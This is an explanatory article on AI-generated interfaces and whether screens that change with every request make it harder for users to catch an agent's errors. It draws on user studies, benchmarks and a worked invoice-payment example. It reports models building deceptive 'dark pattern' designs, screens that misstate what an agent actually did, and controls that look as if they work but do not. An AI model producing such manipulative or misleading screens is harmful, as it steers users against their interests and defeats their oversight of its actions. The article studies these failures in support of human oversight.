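# Generated on-the-fly interfaces and users' ability to notice agent errors

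## What generated interfaces are, and why a changing screen might hide errors

A generative interface is a screen, form or small tool that an AI model composes for a particular request. Writers in the field often call this "generative UI", where UI stands for user interface. For example, a person who asks a chatbot to split a restaurant bill may now get a working calculator with fields for the tip and the number of guests. In most other software, designers and programmers settle the layout in advance, and everyone finds the same buttons in the same places.

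The design of such screens matters more when AI systems carry out tasks as well as answer questions. These systems, called agents, use software to do things like book a flight, pay a bill or edit files. The person who set the task is often the last one who can stop an agent's mistake before it takes effect, and has little except the screen to judge by. People often notice that something is wrong because a familiar screen looks different, and a screen that is new every time might remove this cue. No published experiment appears to compare directly how well people catch errors on stable and generated screens, so the case that generated screens hide errors rests on indirect evidence and argument.

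### How a request becomes a screen

The idea of generating interfaces is older than language models. *Automating the Application of HCI Principles* (2026), an overview of the field, traces it to earlier programs that derived screens for different devices from an abstract description of a task. It treats generation by language models as a "stochastic continuation" of that work. Stochastic means that chance plays a part, so the same request can produce different layouts at different times.

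Google's research system, described in *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026), shows the process at its simplest. The model receives the user's request along with long instructions that cover the goal, how to plan, worked examples and common errors to avoid. It can also use tools such as search and image generation. The model then writes a complete web page, a few small programs repair typical faults, and the user's browser displays the result.

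*Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with more stages between the request and the page. The system first turns the request into a specification of the main goal, the features and the parts the page will need. It then plans the interface on two levels. A graph sets out which views the user can move between, and a finite state machine for each part of the page lists its possible states and the events, such as a click, that move it from one state to another. The model writes code only after this planning. Next, a language model creates a scoring scheme specific to the request and grades several candidate pages out of 100. The system regenerates from the best candidate until one scores at least 90 or five rounds have passed. Because the scoring scheme covers only the current request, a page gets no points for resembling one the same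 user saw earlier.

Every such system has a host application, the program that shows the user what the model generates and connects it to real actions. Products differ in how much the host application leaves to the model. Google Cloud's *What is Generative UI?* distinguishes three levels of freedom for the model.

With fixed templates, designers build each widget by hand, and the model only chooses one and fills it in. A weather card, for example, has the same layout every time. Google Cloud calls this "static" generation, and Leviathan and colleagues call it "Templated UI".

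With a component catalog, the host application holds a fixed set of parts, such as cards, lists, date pickers and buttons. The model sends a structured description of which parts to show, how to arrange them and what data to put in them. Google's toolkit A2UI works this way. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's A2UI turns AI agent replies into forms, maps and cards* that agents using the toolkit may draw only components the app has already registered. Because the description is data, the host application does not have to run code that a model wrote.

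With free code, the model writes the page itself, as in Google's research system. It can therefore produce things no template covers, including games and simulations.

Engineers have practical reasons for preferring a catalog. *Portal UX Agent* (2025) describes a trend towards having models select and configure components, because the output is then easier to predict and validate. *TaskArtisan* (2026) says that generating code directly is flexible but can produce unreliable interfaces. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) mentions that a generated form could submit the user's data to an unexpected address. These reasons come from designers' judgment rather than from measurements.

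The three degrees also differ in how much a returning user will recognise. A template keeps its layout. A catalog keeps the look of each part, but the selection and arrangement change. Free code can change everything, unless the instructions hold something constant. When Leviathan and colleagues specified colours and fonts in detail, the generated pages followed the style, down to the images and icons. The layout can still change when the style is uniform, so an account number can appear in the usual typeface but in a new place.

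### Who uses them

Generative interfaces have moved from research systems into widely used products. In 2025, Google launched its version, which builds custom layouts and tools, in AI Mode, its conversational search. In June 2026 it was planning to make interactive visuals there free to all Search users, according to McNeal (2026) in *AI Mode in Google Search will soon let everyone build interactive diagrams*. Southern (2026) reported in *Google Expands Generative UI Beyond AI Mode Into AI Overviews* that by August the custom layouts and tools had started to reach AI Overviews, Google's AI-written search summaries.

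OpenAI followed on 7 October 2026 with Intelligent UI, a ChatGPT feature released alongside the GPT-6 models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe answers that combine text, pictures and interactive elements, including side-by-side comparisons, diagrams, calculators, bill splitters and games. ChatGPT can choose the format, and can still answer in plain text where that works best. Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers got the feature first, and the rollout to Free and Go users began the next day. GPT-6 could also start answering before it had finished working and add findings afterwards, so an answer may grow while someone is reading it.

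Intelligent UI appears to be a catalog system. In *With GPT-6, ChatGPT's responses are much more visually appealing and interactive*, Wheatley (2026) reports learning at OpenAI's press briefing that the model builds its visuals from a library of components. The demonstrations there included a breakdown of a seven-speed bicycle with a button for learning more about each part, and a plan for a lamb roast that recalculated the ingredients when the user changed the number of guests.

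These mostly present answers, and an error such as a wrong quantity of lamb does little harm. OpenAI's always-on agents, which it calls dots, are a separate product. But the two are becoming more alike. According to OpenAI, plugins in ChatGPT have been able to include interactive panels and forms since 29 September 2026, and Rijo describes chat replies that become booking screens. It would take little more to generate a screen on which someone approves a payment that an agent has prepared.

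### What users gain

People prefer these interfaces to ordinary formatted text by a wide margin. Leviathan and colleagues sampled 100 requests from LMArena, a public site where people compare chatbots, dropped eight, and showed raters pairs of answers in different formats. The raters preferred the generated page to the text in 82.8% of comparisons and preferred the text in 13.9%. On a second set of requests, all for information, they preferred the generated page 90.5% of the time. Neither figure accounts for waiting time, because the raters saw pages prepared in advance, whereas generating a page often takes a minute or two.

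The same study included a harder comparison, against pages that hired web developers built for each request. The developers were encouraged to use AI tools. Raters preferred the developer's page in 50.0% of comparisons and the generated one in 35.3%, and had no preference in the rest, so they judged the generated page at least as good about half the time. Formatted text is the more realistic comparison, because ordinary users don't have a web developer to build a page for each question.

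Chen and colleagues found much the same when they tested a different system with 100 requests and 428 paid annotators. Annotators preferred its generated interfaces to text chat from Claude 3.7, the model they were built on, by 84% to 12%. The team had removed Claude's interactive attachments from the chat answers, which made them somewhat weaker than the real product's. The margin over GPT-4o was narrower, 69% to 30%. The preference for generated interfaces was strongest in data analysis, at 93.8%, and fell to 50% for questions about advanced machine learning, where a linear explanation served about as well.

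Generated interfaces can also meet needs that a design team did not foresee. Google Cloud emphasizes that a model can assemble a tool for a request that no existing screen covers. The quality of such tools varied in one journalist's trial of Intelligent UI. Pathak (2026), in *I made 4 apps with ChatGPT's Intelligent UI*, got a clean bill splitter within seconds and a useful planner for a trip to Goa, which asked about preferences and offered a budgeting tool. A coffee-brewing companion looked impressive, but its timer did not run, even after a rebuild, and its tasting journal lost its entries when the session ended.

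All of this evidence is about whether people like a page and find it useful. Neither preference study tested whether people would notice a mistake planted in a page, and neither followed people who repeated the same task over many months. One of Chen's annotators preferred the chatbot because most people already know it, and described the generated page as "a somewhat complex and unfamiliar app". Chen and colleagues treat this as a minority preference that users may outgrow, but unfamiliarity could also make an agent's errors harder to catch.

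### A monthly invoice with the wrong account number

A bookkeeper at a small company might use an agent to help pay the same packaging supplier every month. The agent reads the supplier's invoice, prepares the bank transfer and shows a screen with the payee, amount, account number and due date. The bookkeeper looks it over and presses a button to approve. One month, the name and amount are right but the account number is wrong. If the bookkeeper approves the transfer, the money goes to a stranger.

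Suppose first that a person designed the payment program's screen. The supplier's name always appears at the top left, with the words "saved payee" and the date of the last payment on the line beneath it. After six months the bookkeeper has formed a mental model of the program, which is a user's working idea of what a system does and how it will respond. *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation* (2026) summarises the design theorist Donald Norman's argument that people form such models by using a system, then rely on them to guide their actions and interpret the results. When a system is complex and opaque, these models are often partial or mistaken, and the bookkeeper may have no idea how the program decides which payees count as saved.

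The "saved payee" line is a stable cue, meaning a feature of a screen that stays the same when all is well, so that a change in it is evidence of a problem. In the bad month, the program finds no saved payee with that account number, so the line is missing. The bookkeeper may not be able to say what is missing, but the screen looks off, and that can be enough to make them read the account number.

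A visible failure is an error the user can see, such as a screen that does not load or Pathak's dead timer. A silent error leaves the screen looking and working as if it were correct. The form that sends its contents to the wrong address would be a silent error if it looked like any other form. Pathak's trial also produced something close to a silent error. ChatGPT built a page of Formula 1 news and standings that did not update itself, and a week later the out-of-date table would have looked just like a current one, except for a warning in a line of small text.

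Whether the wrong account number is a silent error depends on the screen. On the designed screen, the error removes the "saved payee" line, and the bookkeeper, who has seen that line six times, could notice that it is gone. Suppose instead that a model composes a new screen each month. The account number sits in a table in March and on a card beside the supplier's logo in April, and the "saved payee" line appears only in some months. If the line is missing in the month with the wrong number, nothing looks wrong, because it was also missing in February. The same error is therefore silent. On either screen, the bookkeeper could still catch the error by comparing the digits with an old invoice, but it may go unnoticed in months when nobody does.

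### The argument, with invented numbers

The argument is that people who use the same screen repeatedly learn how it looks when things go well. Departures from that look are rare, so when users notice one, they become suspicious and check. If the screen changes every time for reasons unrelated to errors, departures become common, and most of them mean nothing. A user who checks a few and finds nothing wrong has good reason to stop checking, and then misses some errors that a stable screen would have exposed.

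Software testers already face a version of this problem. A common automated test compares a screenshot with a stored image of the expected screen and reports any difference as a possible fault. Google Cloud warns that such tests fail more easily on generated interfaces, where a difference may be only another acceptable layout. It advises testers to check that the necessary parts are present and working, wherever they appear. A program can make these checks on every screen, but a bookkeeper who relied on the look of the page would have to start making them deliberately.

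A small calculation shows how large the effect could be. Every figure in it is invented. Let 2% of the agent's payments be wrong. On the stable screen, let something look odd in 30% of wrong payments and in 1% of correct ones. The chance that an odd-looking payment is wrong then follows from Bayes' rule, which divides the share of payments that are both wrong and odd by the share that are odd for any reason:

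(0.02 × 0.30) / (0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.01) = 0.006 / 0.0158 ≈ 38%

On the generated screen, let something look odd in 35% of wrong payments and in 25% of correct ones:

(0.02 × 0.35) / (0.02 × 0.35 + 0.98 × 0.25) = 0.007 / 0.252 ≈ 2.8%

On the stable screen, an odd look raises the chance of an error from 2% to 38%, and almost anyone would check. On the generated screen it raises the chance from 2% to 2.8%, which is hardly a reason to look up. The same figures for a thousand payments show what the difference means in work:

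| Per 1,000 payments (invented figures) | Stable screen | Generated screen |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong payments that look odd | 6 | 7 |
| Correct payments that look odd | 9.8 | 245 |
| Chance that an odd-looking payment is wrong | 38% | 2.8% |
| Odd-looking payments to check for each error found | 2.6 | 36 |

The generated screen makes slightly more of the wrong payments look odd, seven against six, so a bookkeeper who checked every odd-looking payment would catch more errors with it. The problem is that 245 correct payments also look odd. Even if every wrong payment looked odd on the generated screen, only 7.5% of the odd-looking payments would be wrong. Making fewer correct payments look odd would help much more. If only 5% of correct payments looked odd, and still 35% of wrong ones, 12.5% of the odd-looking payments would be wrong.

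Even on the stable screen, fourteen of the twenty wrong payments look normal, and familiarity with the screen doesn't help users notice them. The stable screen's whole advantage comes from the other six, and it depends on the assumption that errors change how the screen looks. If they never did, a wrong payment would look odd on the stable screen as often as a correct one, 1% of the time. The chance of an error would then still be 2% when a payment looked odd, and a company would lose nothing by switching to generated screens.

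So the first premise to test is that a sizeable share of agent errors change something a regular user could recognise. If agents mostly put wrong values into otherwise correct screens, the 30% figure is far too high.

The argument also depends on people learning a layout well enough to notice departures from it, and experiments with computer menus have some bearing on whether they do. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a usability study of two commercial agents, users built their mental models from outcomes rather than from clear cues in the system. Someone who learns this way would discover a wrong account number only after the supplier complained. None of the participants had used an agent before, so the study doesn't show what people would learn from a year of using one for monthly invoices. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), the description of a research workshop,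 suggests that agents may be harder to form a model of because they are opaque, adapt over time and act across many applications. The organisers offer this as a reason for research, not as a finding.

Users may also notice that something differs from what they expected and still not act on it. A bookkeeper with forty invoices to clear, for example, can easily decide that the bank has redesigned its page.

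The result depends mostly on the 25% figure. That figure is based on the assumptions that generated screens vary in the places where users look for reassurance, and that users never get used to the variation. Either assumption could be false. The figure would be lower if the catalog always drew the payee in the same way, or if the host application drew the approval screen itself. Users might also learn the range of layouts a model tends to produce. A generated screen could also show evidence that the designed one lacks, such as this month's account number beside the previous six.

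The last premise is that the stable screen keeps the user's attention, but people pay less attention to things they see repeatedly, an effect called habituation. A bookkeeper who has approved the same screen sixty times may press the button without looking at the screen, and so fail to notice the missing line, however reliable a cue it is. Some variation might help in that case.

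## Listing the errors a user would have to catch

How much a stable layout helps depends on which mistakes agents and their generated screens make. The table below lists six, with the bookkeeper's monthly invoice as the example. The last column names a record, kept outside the generated screen, that would show whether the mistake had happened.

| Error | Example with the invoice | What the bookkeeper could see | Outside record needed |
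|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acts wrongly and the screen shows it accurately | The transfer goes to the wrong account, and the screen shows that account number | The wrong digits | The supplier's account number from an earlier payment |
| The screen misstates what the agent did | The screen shows the right number, but the transfer contains another | Nothing wrong | The bank's copy of the pending transfer |
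| A control does something other than its label indicates | "Save draft" sends the payment | Nothing until after pressing it | A log of the commands the button sends |
| A needed choice or warning is missing | The bank warns that the name and account don't match, but the screen leaves this out | A gap, for someone who knows what belongs there | The list of warnings the bank returned |
| A later revision undoes a correction | The bookkeeper fixes the number, then changes the payment date, and the old number returns | The old digits, in a field already checked | A history of the bookkeeper's corrections |
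| The design steers the user | "Pay now" is large and green, and "Check details" is a faint link | Both options, though perhaps not the steering | A list of the available options, without the styling |

The difference between the top two rows matters most to the bookkeeper. A careful reader can catch a wrong account number on the screen. But if the screen shows the right number and the transfer contains a different one, reading the screen won't reveal the error. This mismatch can come from a bug or from an attacker who alters the description the host application uses to draw the screen.

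No study appears to have counted all six errors in one system. Researchers have measured some of them separately, using different tasks, models and definitions, so the rates below cannot be compared to find the most common error. The rates also measure only how often errors occur, not how often people notice them.

### The right action with the wrong details

*When Interfaces Speak* (2026) describes a test in which an agent has to complete bookings, orders and appointments through a screen generated for each task. The requests deliberately leave out details. The agent searches a database for what it can find, a model writes a screen to collect the rest, and another model plays the user and fills it in. The agent then carries out the action. A session counts as a success only if the final state of the database exactly matches the intended one.

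The researchers sorted the outcomes of 1,200 sessions, 300 for each of four systems. GENUI-4B is a small system they trained for this kind of task.

| System | Success | No valid interaction with the screen | Right action, wrong details or result | Action rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98 | 124 | 71 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 101 | 87 | 102 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93 | 82 | 124 | 1 |
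| GENUI-4B | 108 | 123 | 59 | 10 |

Of the 800 failures, 52.0% happened because the simulated user never managed to operate the screen, and 44.5% ended with the right action but wrong details or a wrong result. The agent did not choose the wrong kind of action in any session.

A person faced with a screen that nobody can operate would at least know that the task had not gone through. The simulated user may have caused some of these failures, because it worked by writing a script that could go wrong.

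Wrong details are easier to miss. In one flight-booking task, the generated screen had a cabin-class field locked to "Economy" when the user wanted premium economy. In a hotel task, the user needed to select two hotels from a list that allowed only one. A person would discover the hotel problem when they tried to select the second hotel, but could easily skim past "Economy" because it appeared where a cabin class normally would.

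Claude Opus 5 had the fewest unusable screens and the most sessions that ended with wrong details. This is partly because a session could only end with wrong details if it got past the screen. But among sessions that did, 57% ended with wrong details for Claude Opus 5, against 40% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 33% for GENUI-4B. The scoring was strict and counted even a reordered list or a differently worded note as wrong, so there were fewer harmful mistakes than the table suggests. One session per task is weak evidence about any single model. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that newer models, which will probably produce fewer unusable screens, will also make fewer errors that look normal.

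### Working tools that answer the wrong question

The clearest evidence of screens that misstate what lies behind them comes from what-if tools, which let someone change one number, such as advertising spending, and see the predicted effect on another, such as sales. In *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications*, Gathani, Zeng and colleagues (2026) assembled 405 what-if questions about five business datasets, 181 written by people and the rest by GPT-4o. For each question, two researchers recorded the intended analysis in six parts: which data to include, what to predict, which inputs to change, what limits to respect, what goal to pursue and what type of analysis to run.

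The team then gave 150 of the questions to GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model had one attempt to write a program that trained a predictive model and displayed an interactive page. The researchers had already used other questions to refine the instructions to prevent ordinary coding mistakes. Another model graded the results, and it agreed with a human grader on 90% of judgments in a check of 40 interfaces.

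Many attempts failed visibly. GPT-5 produced no working interface in 20.7% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 17.3%. Of the working interfaces, 35.5% to 81.9%, depending on the model, had an error in at least one of the six parts. The models had particular trouble with goals and limits, which they got wrong in up to 77.5% and 58.2%, respectively, of the questions that had them.

One question was how far paid views and Google impressions would have to rise for a division's sales to pass $950,000 in weeks with fewer than 15,000 impressions from affiliates. GPT-5 built a complete-looking page with sliders, summary cards and a coloured chart of predicted sales. According to the page, the target was out of reach, and the highest possible prediction was $933,027.

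The code contained two mistakes. It applied the affiliate limit when calculating the starting values, but trained the predictive model on all the division's weeks. The code also tried only a fixed set of increases, which barely changed the predicted sales. The tool the researchers built by their own method found increases that met the target, with predicted sales of $1,253,612. A manager who trusted GPT-5's page might have given up on an achievable goal.

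Nothing on that page would have alerted the manager to the error, even if the same cards had appeared in the same places every week. A bookkeeper would have the same problem if a screen showed "no duplicate invoices" when the agent had checked only the current month. To catch either error, the user needs a record of which data the program used.

The mismatch rates call for some caution because people disagreed about what the questions meant. The two researchers who recorded the intended analyses initially differed on 44.2% of them. In one question, the researchers took weeks with "high promotional activity" to mean weeks with high sales. Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead used weeks with many promotional impressions, arguably the more natural reading, and displayed that definition on the page. Gathani and colleagues describe the substitution as undetectable from the interface, but a user who read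 the label could have caught it. The count of silent errors therefore includes some reasonable interpretations and some that the user could have checked.

The models in this test are no longer the latest. GPT-5 failed to produce a working page less than half as often as the older GPT-4o, and newer models probably fail even less often. They may also misread fewer questions, but better coding ability won't help a model work out what an ambiguous question means.

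### Writing down the analysis before drawing the screen

Gathani and colleagues propose that the model first write down its interpretation as a declared specification, a short structured list with a named field for each part of the analysis. An ordinary program then turns the specification into a page by fixed rules, so the same specification always gives the same page. Each type of question has its own standard chart and controls.

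The specifications were still often wrong. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a specification for each of the 405 questions, and 52.42% of the 1,215 were correct. Of the 578 faulty ones, 58 did not produce a page. The other 520 produced a working page with the wrong analysis. In one case, the user asked which factors best predicted an outcome, and the model entered −5 instead of 5 for the number of factors to list. The page showed the least important factors in the same format as a correct ranking.

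A specification lets someone find a mistake by comparing a few named fields with the question, without reading a whole program. For each faulty specification, the researchers told the model which type of error it had made and showed it worked corrections. This reduced the number of faulty specifications from 578 to 238 and raised the share of correct ones to 80.42%, though some repairs damaged neighbouring fields that had been right. The models were much worse at finding errors themselves. When the researchers asked only whether a specification contained a mistake, the models were right roughly six times in ten.

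The 80.42% figure therefore depends on people who knew both the intended answer and the specification language. The researchers did not test whether ordinary users could read a specification, and they regard that test as the essential next step. They also used a different sample and scoring method from the earlier experiment, so the results don't show how much more accurate the approach is than writing the page directly.

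The fixed rules could also restore some of the benefits of a stable layout. If questions about one group of customers always produced a page with a filter for that group, a regular user might notice when the filter was missing. The researchers did not test this either.

### Controls that look as if they work

People often ask for changes to a generated page after seeing it. *EvoGenUI-Bench* (Peng, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models handle such requests, using 150 tasks. Each task has five turns, an initial request followed by four changes to the same page. A third of the tasks involve presenting information, a third involve interactive tools such as simulators, and a third involve pages connected to outside systems, where the user can read and change records.

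The researchers tested eight models: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3.6-Plus, Qwen3-Coder and GLM-4.5-Air. Another model operated each page in a browser and graded its presentation, whether it worked, and whether the page, the accompanying message and the system's records agreed. A turn passed only if it scored at least four out of five on each. In a sample of 240 turns, the grader's decision matched the majority of three human judges 86.7% of the time.

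Peng and colleagues assigned a main cause to each of 2,750 failed turns. Poor organisation was the most common, with 859 cases. It included overlapping or cut-off text that any user could see. In 586 cases, part of the page did not update after the user changed something it depended on. In another 460, a control looked usable but did not work, and in 289 the page contradicted the outside system.

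A drone simulator built by Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model tested, shows how a user could miss such a fault. The page had a button to run a gust test, along with pass or fail badges and a written diagnosis. The grading model tried three different control settings, and every run gave the same 100% overshoot and ten-second settling time. The setting on the screen changed each time, so the page seemed to respond. Someone who ran the test only once would have had no reason to doubt the result.

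Faults like this are hard to see in a screenshot. The researchers repeated the grading on 240 turns, half of them faulty, while withholding one type of evidence at a time. Without the record of what happened when the grading model used the page, accuracy fell from 87.5% to 55.0%, barely better than guessing. Without the screenshot, it fell only to 78.3%. These results come from an automated grader and may not apply to people, but a bookkeeper who approves a payment based on how the screen looks also has no record of what the buttons do.

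### Corrections that disappear

In this test the model rewrote all of the page's code at every turn, so each revision could break something that already worked. Peng and colleagues measured how often a correct turn was followed by another correct one. Across the eight models this happened 66.5% of the time, but only 52.4% for pages connected to outside systems. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall rate, 83.6%, though on connected pages GPT-5.5 scored higher, at 72.7% against 68.6%. Even Claude Opus 4.7 got all five turns right in only 37.3% of tasks.

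In some of these failures, the model kept all the earlier work and only got the new request wrong. The researchers examined 110 failures and found lost or damaged earlier behaviour in 58 of them. If that share holds for the rest, about 18% of revisions to a correct page broke something that had worked (0.335 × 0.527). Stronger models would lower this rate, since the weakest model in the test kept a page correct only 42.2% of the time, about half as often as the best.

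The bookkeeper may miss a corrected field that changes back, because the correction feels finished. After fixing the account number and asking for a later payment date, they will probably check the date on the new screen and not reread the number. Keeping both fields in the same place would make the old number easier to spot, but only for someone who remembered the digits. If the host application stored each correction, it could compare the new screen with the stored values and mark any field that had changed back.

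### Missing information and designs that steer

Deceptive designs, also called dark patterns, push people towards choices that benefit a company at their expense. In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked four models for 15 common shopping-site components, such as a cart or a membership form. When the instructions favoured neither the shop nor the customer, 52.5% of the 360 components contained at least one deceptive design. This rose to 68.3% when sales goals were added to the instructions and fell to 46.7% when usability rules were added, though the decrease could be due to chance.

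Of all 1,080 components, 55.8% contained a deceptive design. DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest rate, at 46.3%, followed by GPT-4.1 at 55.9%, Grok 3 Beta at 60.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 60.7%. The rate varied more by type of component than by model. All 72 banners for special offers contained a deceptive design, as did 81.9% of the forms for cancelling a membership, but only 5.6% of search panels did. The researchers did not include a screen for approving a payment.

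"Deceptive" is a broad term here. Colour accounted for 226 of roughly 1,060 instances, mostly bright buttons and banners that encouraged people to act. The models had to explain their designs, and the researchers used these explanations to decide what counted. A green button could count because the model had chosen it to create a "positive association", which many shoppers would not call deception. Human designers use such tactics too. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) cites a 2019 crawl that found dark patterns on 11% of about 11,000 shopping sites. That crawl counted whole sites and used different methods, so the two figures don't show that models are worse than people.

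The omissions are more relevant to the bookkeeper. Among membership forms that collected personal details, over 66% had no privacy policy. Some shopping carts had no way to remove an item. Chen, Shen and colleagues point out that missing elements are harder to detect than misleading ones, because noticing them requires a clear idea of what should be there.

The researchers also tried to reduce deceptive designs by changing the instructions, using two of the models and six types of component. The version with the lowest rate of deceptive designs listed human values such as privacy, informed consent and autonomy. With it, 38.9% of components contained a deceptive design, compared with 54.2% under neutral instructions. The whole reduction came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which went from 22 deceptive components out of 36 to 11. DeepSeek-V3 stayed at 17. The differences between the sets of instructions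 were not statistically significant.

All four models are more than a year old, and no one seems to have published a repeat with newer ones. Newer models may follow such instructions more reliably. But the two models the researchers class as reasoning-oriented, Grok 3 Beta and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the highest rates in the audit, so greater capability alone may not solve the problem.

### Which errors a stable layout could expose

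A stable layout helps users most when a choice or warning that usually appears is missing. But if the payment screen has never shown the bank's warnings, the bookkeeper has no reason to expect one.

It could also help users notice a lost correction, because they can look for the corrected value in the same place as before. It could also help them notice steering that begins suddenly, such as a "Check details" button that shrinks to a faint link one month. But a design that has steered users from the start will look normal to them.

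Wrong details are harder to expose this way, because a wrong account number in its usual place looks much like a right one unless it also changes something else. In the earlier example, the "saved payee" line disappeared only because the program had compared the number with a stored list, and the fixed layout made the result easy to see.

A stable layout does not help users notice that a screen shows correct-looking information about a different transfer or from a flawed analysis. It also does not help them spot a miswired button before they press it. A regular user might notice afterwards that the usual confirmation has not appeared, but the payment may already have been sent.

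None of these studies gives a figure to replace the invented 30% of wrong payments that looked odd on the stable screen, but they suggest that 30% is too high for a layout that is merely consistent. Wrong details made up 44.5% of the failures in *When Interfaces Speak*, and most of the faulty specifications in the what-if study produced a normal-looking page. A figure near 30% is more plausible if the host application also checks the agent's work against outside records and always shows the result in the same place.

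## Judging what a familiar layout contributes

A bookkeeper who uses one payment screen for months can learn where each item is, which items normally appear and what each button does. Each kind of knowledge could help them catch a different error. If they know where the account number is, they will find it quickly when they want to check it. If they expect a "saved payee" line, they can notice when it is missing. And if pressing "Save draft" has always returned them to the list of invoices, they have reason to worry when a payment receipt appears instead.

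Most of the relevant experiments predate AI-generated screens. They measured people's search speed, satisfaction or memory, so they provide only indirect evidence about whether users notice agent errors.

### Remembering where things are

People remember the general arrangement of a space and use it to find things there. *The Keyhole Effect* (Reddy, 2026) applies this to software. When the parts of a screen keep their positions, users build a mental map of them and can go straight to the one they need. Reddy mainly criticizes chat windows, where each new message pushes the earlier ones out of place, but the same reasoning applies to a payment screen that shows the account number in a table in March and on a card in April. The paper relies on earlier research and reports no new experiment.

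Some of this learning happens without people knowing it. In *Contextual cueing*, Chun and Jiang (1998) ran six experiments in which 108 people had to find a target among other shapes. Half of the arrangements recurred throughout the session, with the target in the same place each time. People found the target faster in these than in new arrangements, an effect known as contextual cueing. In experiments with letters, the gain can take from a few to dozens of repetitions to appear, and it tends to be under a tenth of a second.

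Saving a tenth of a second is of little use to a bookkeeper, but the result matters because it shows that people had learned to link an arrangement with the target's position. When Chun and Jiang repeated an arrangement without keeping the target in a consistent place, people got no faster.

In a follow-up study, *Implicit, long-term spatial contextual memory*, people could not consciously recognise the arrangements that had helped them, and instructions to memorise the arrangements did not improve their learning. This fits the idea that a bookkeeper might sense that a screen looks off without being able to say why, but doesn't confirm it, because nobody in these experiments had to report that something was wrong.

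In *Improved target detection (fewer LBFTS errors) in the repeated displays contributes to Contextual Cueing*, Choi, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) tracked people's eyes during a search for a T among Ls and studied mistakes as well as speed. People sometimes look straight at a target and fail to recognise it, which is called a "look but fail to see" error. They made this error less often in repeated displays than in new ones. The researchers found the same pattern when they reanalysed data from an experiment they had published in 2020.

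This suggests that a bookkeeper who deliberately checks the account number is less likely to fail when the number is in its usual place. But the participants knew they were looking for a T, and it was where it had always been. A bookkeeper who suspects nothing isn't looking for anything in particular, and the sign of an error may be something absent from the screen, such as a "saved payee" line.

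The benefit is also easy to lose. When researchers in later experiments let people learn an arrangement and then moved only the target, the gain vanished and came back slowly with further practice. A generated screen that keeps its general look but moves the account number could have the same effect. Objects may matter as well as positions. Krech, Remington and Lee (2026), in *When does what matter to where?*, describe earlier work with real-world objects in which people got faster only when both the objects and their locations repeated. A component catalog does not fix positions, so it may give users little of this benefit.

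### Menus that rearrange themselves

Before language models, the closest thing to a generated interface was an adaptive one, which changes automatically based on what the user does. The menus in Microsoft Office 2000, for example, hid items the user had not used recently.

Findlater and McGrenere (2004), in *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus*, gave 27 students three kinds of menu, each with up to four items above a dividing line and the rest below. In the static menu, the top items never changed. In the adaptive menu, the program chose recently and frequently used items for the top and could change them after every selection. In the adaptable menu, the students chose the top items themselves.

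To imitate real work, the researchers drew sequences of 200 selections from records of an office assistant using Microsoft Word over 20 weeks, and disguised the commands as cities, drinks and so on. Each student went through the same sequence twice with each menu. The times and errors below come from the second round.

| Menu | Average time for 200 selections | Average wrong selections | Students who liked it best |
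|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 307 seconds | 6.8 | 4 |
| Adaptable | 319 seconds | 6.6 | 15 |
| Adaptive | 332 seconds | 6.9 | 8 |

The adaptive menu was about 8% slower than the static one, and the static menu was faster whichever order people tried them in. Five students did not customise the adaptable menu properly or at all. The other 22 were as fast with it as with the static menu, not counting the time they spent setting it up. The researchers knew in advance which items the sequence used most and put those at the top of the static menu, an advantage it would rarely have in practice.

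The number of wrong selections hardly differed. Students who could not rely on position may have read the labels instead, which took longer. Bookkeepers might do the same with generated screens, and might even read more carefully. But this experiment can't show whether bookkeepers would notice an agent's mistake, because the wrong selections were the students' own and the program marked each one with a red cross.

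Of the 27 students, 23 preferred a menu that could change, although the static one was at least as fast. How much raters like generated pages may also be a poor guide to how well people work with them.

How often a layout changes also seems to matter. *Design Space and Evaluation Challenges of Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces*, a review by Findlater and Gajos (2009), contrasts the slow adaptive menu with an earlier one that moved the most-used items to the top once and then stayed the same. That menu was faster than an ordinary one. Some later designs avoid the problem by changing which items stand out without moving any of them. A payment screen that a company generates once and keeps is similar to the menu that changed once. A company that generates a new screen for every payment may lose more than the students did, since the adaptive menu changed only which four items were at the top.

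People can also cope better with some changes than with others. In *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces* (2008), Gajos, Everitt and colleagues asked 23 people to find and click buttons in a modified version of Word. Every button kept its usual place, but an extra toolbar in the top right corner held copies of eight buttons. The toolbar showed the eight most recently used buttons in the predictable version and a randomly changing set in the other. The researchers also varied the toolbar's accuracy, meaning how often it contained the button the person needed.

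| Toolbar | Accuracy | Time for the task | Used the toolbar when it had the right button | Feeling of control (out of 7) | Frustration (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50% | 196 seconds | 69% | 3.19 | 4.23 |
| Random | 70% | 176 seconds | 89% | 4.27 | 2.55 |
| Predictable | 50% | 199 seconds | 73% | 4.41 | 3.50 |
| Predictable | 70% | 177 seconds | 84% | 5.05 | 2.73 |

The more accurate toolbar made people about 10% faster and less frustrated. Predictability made no measurable difference to speed, but it made people feel more in control. The original buttons never moved, so anyone who disliked the toolbar could ignore it and click where they always had. Users can't do that when the whole screen changes, so these results don't show that accurate guesses about what users need would make up for a generated interface being hard to predict.

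The experiment does suggest that people quickly learn what follows an action. Each task took at most five minutes, and most participants worked out that clicking a button would put it in the predictable toolbar. They also seemed to know when to look there. In eye-tracking sessions, 16 of the participants looked at the toolbar in vain 34% of the time when it was predictable and 41% of the time when it was random. The sample was small, so the difference is only suggestive.

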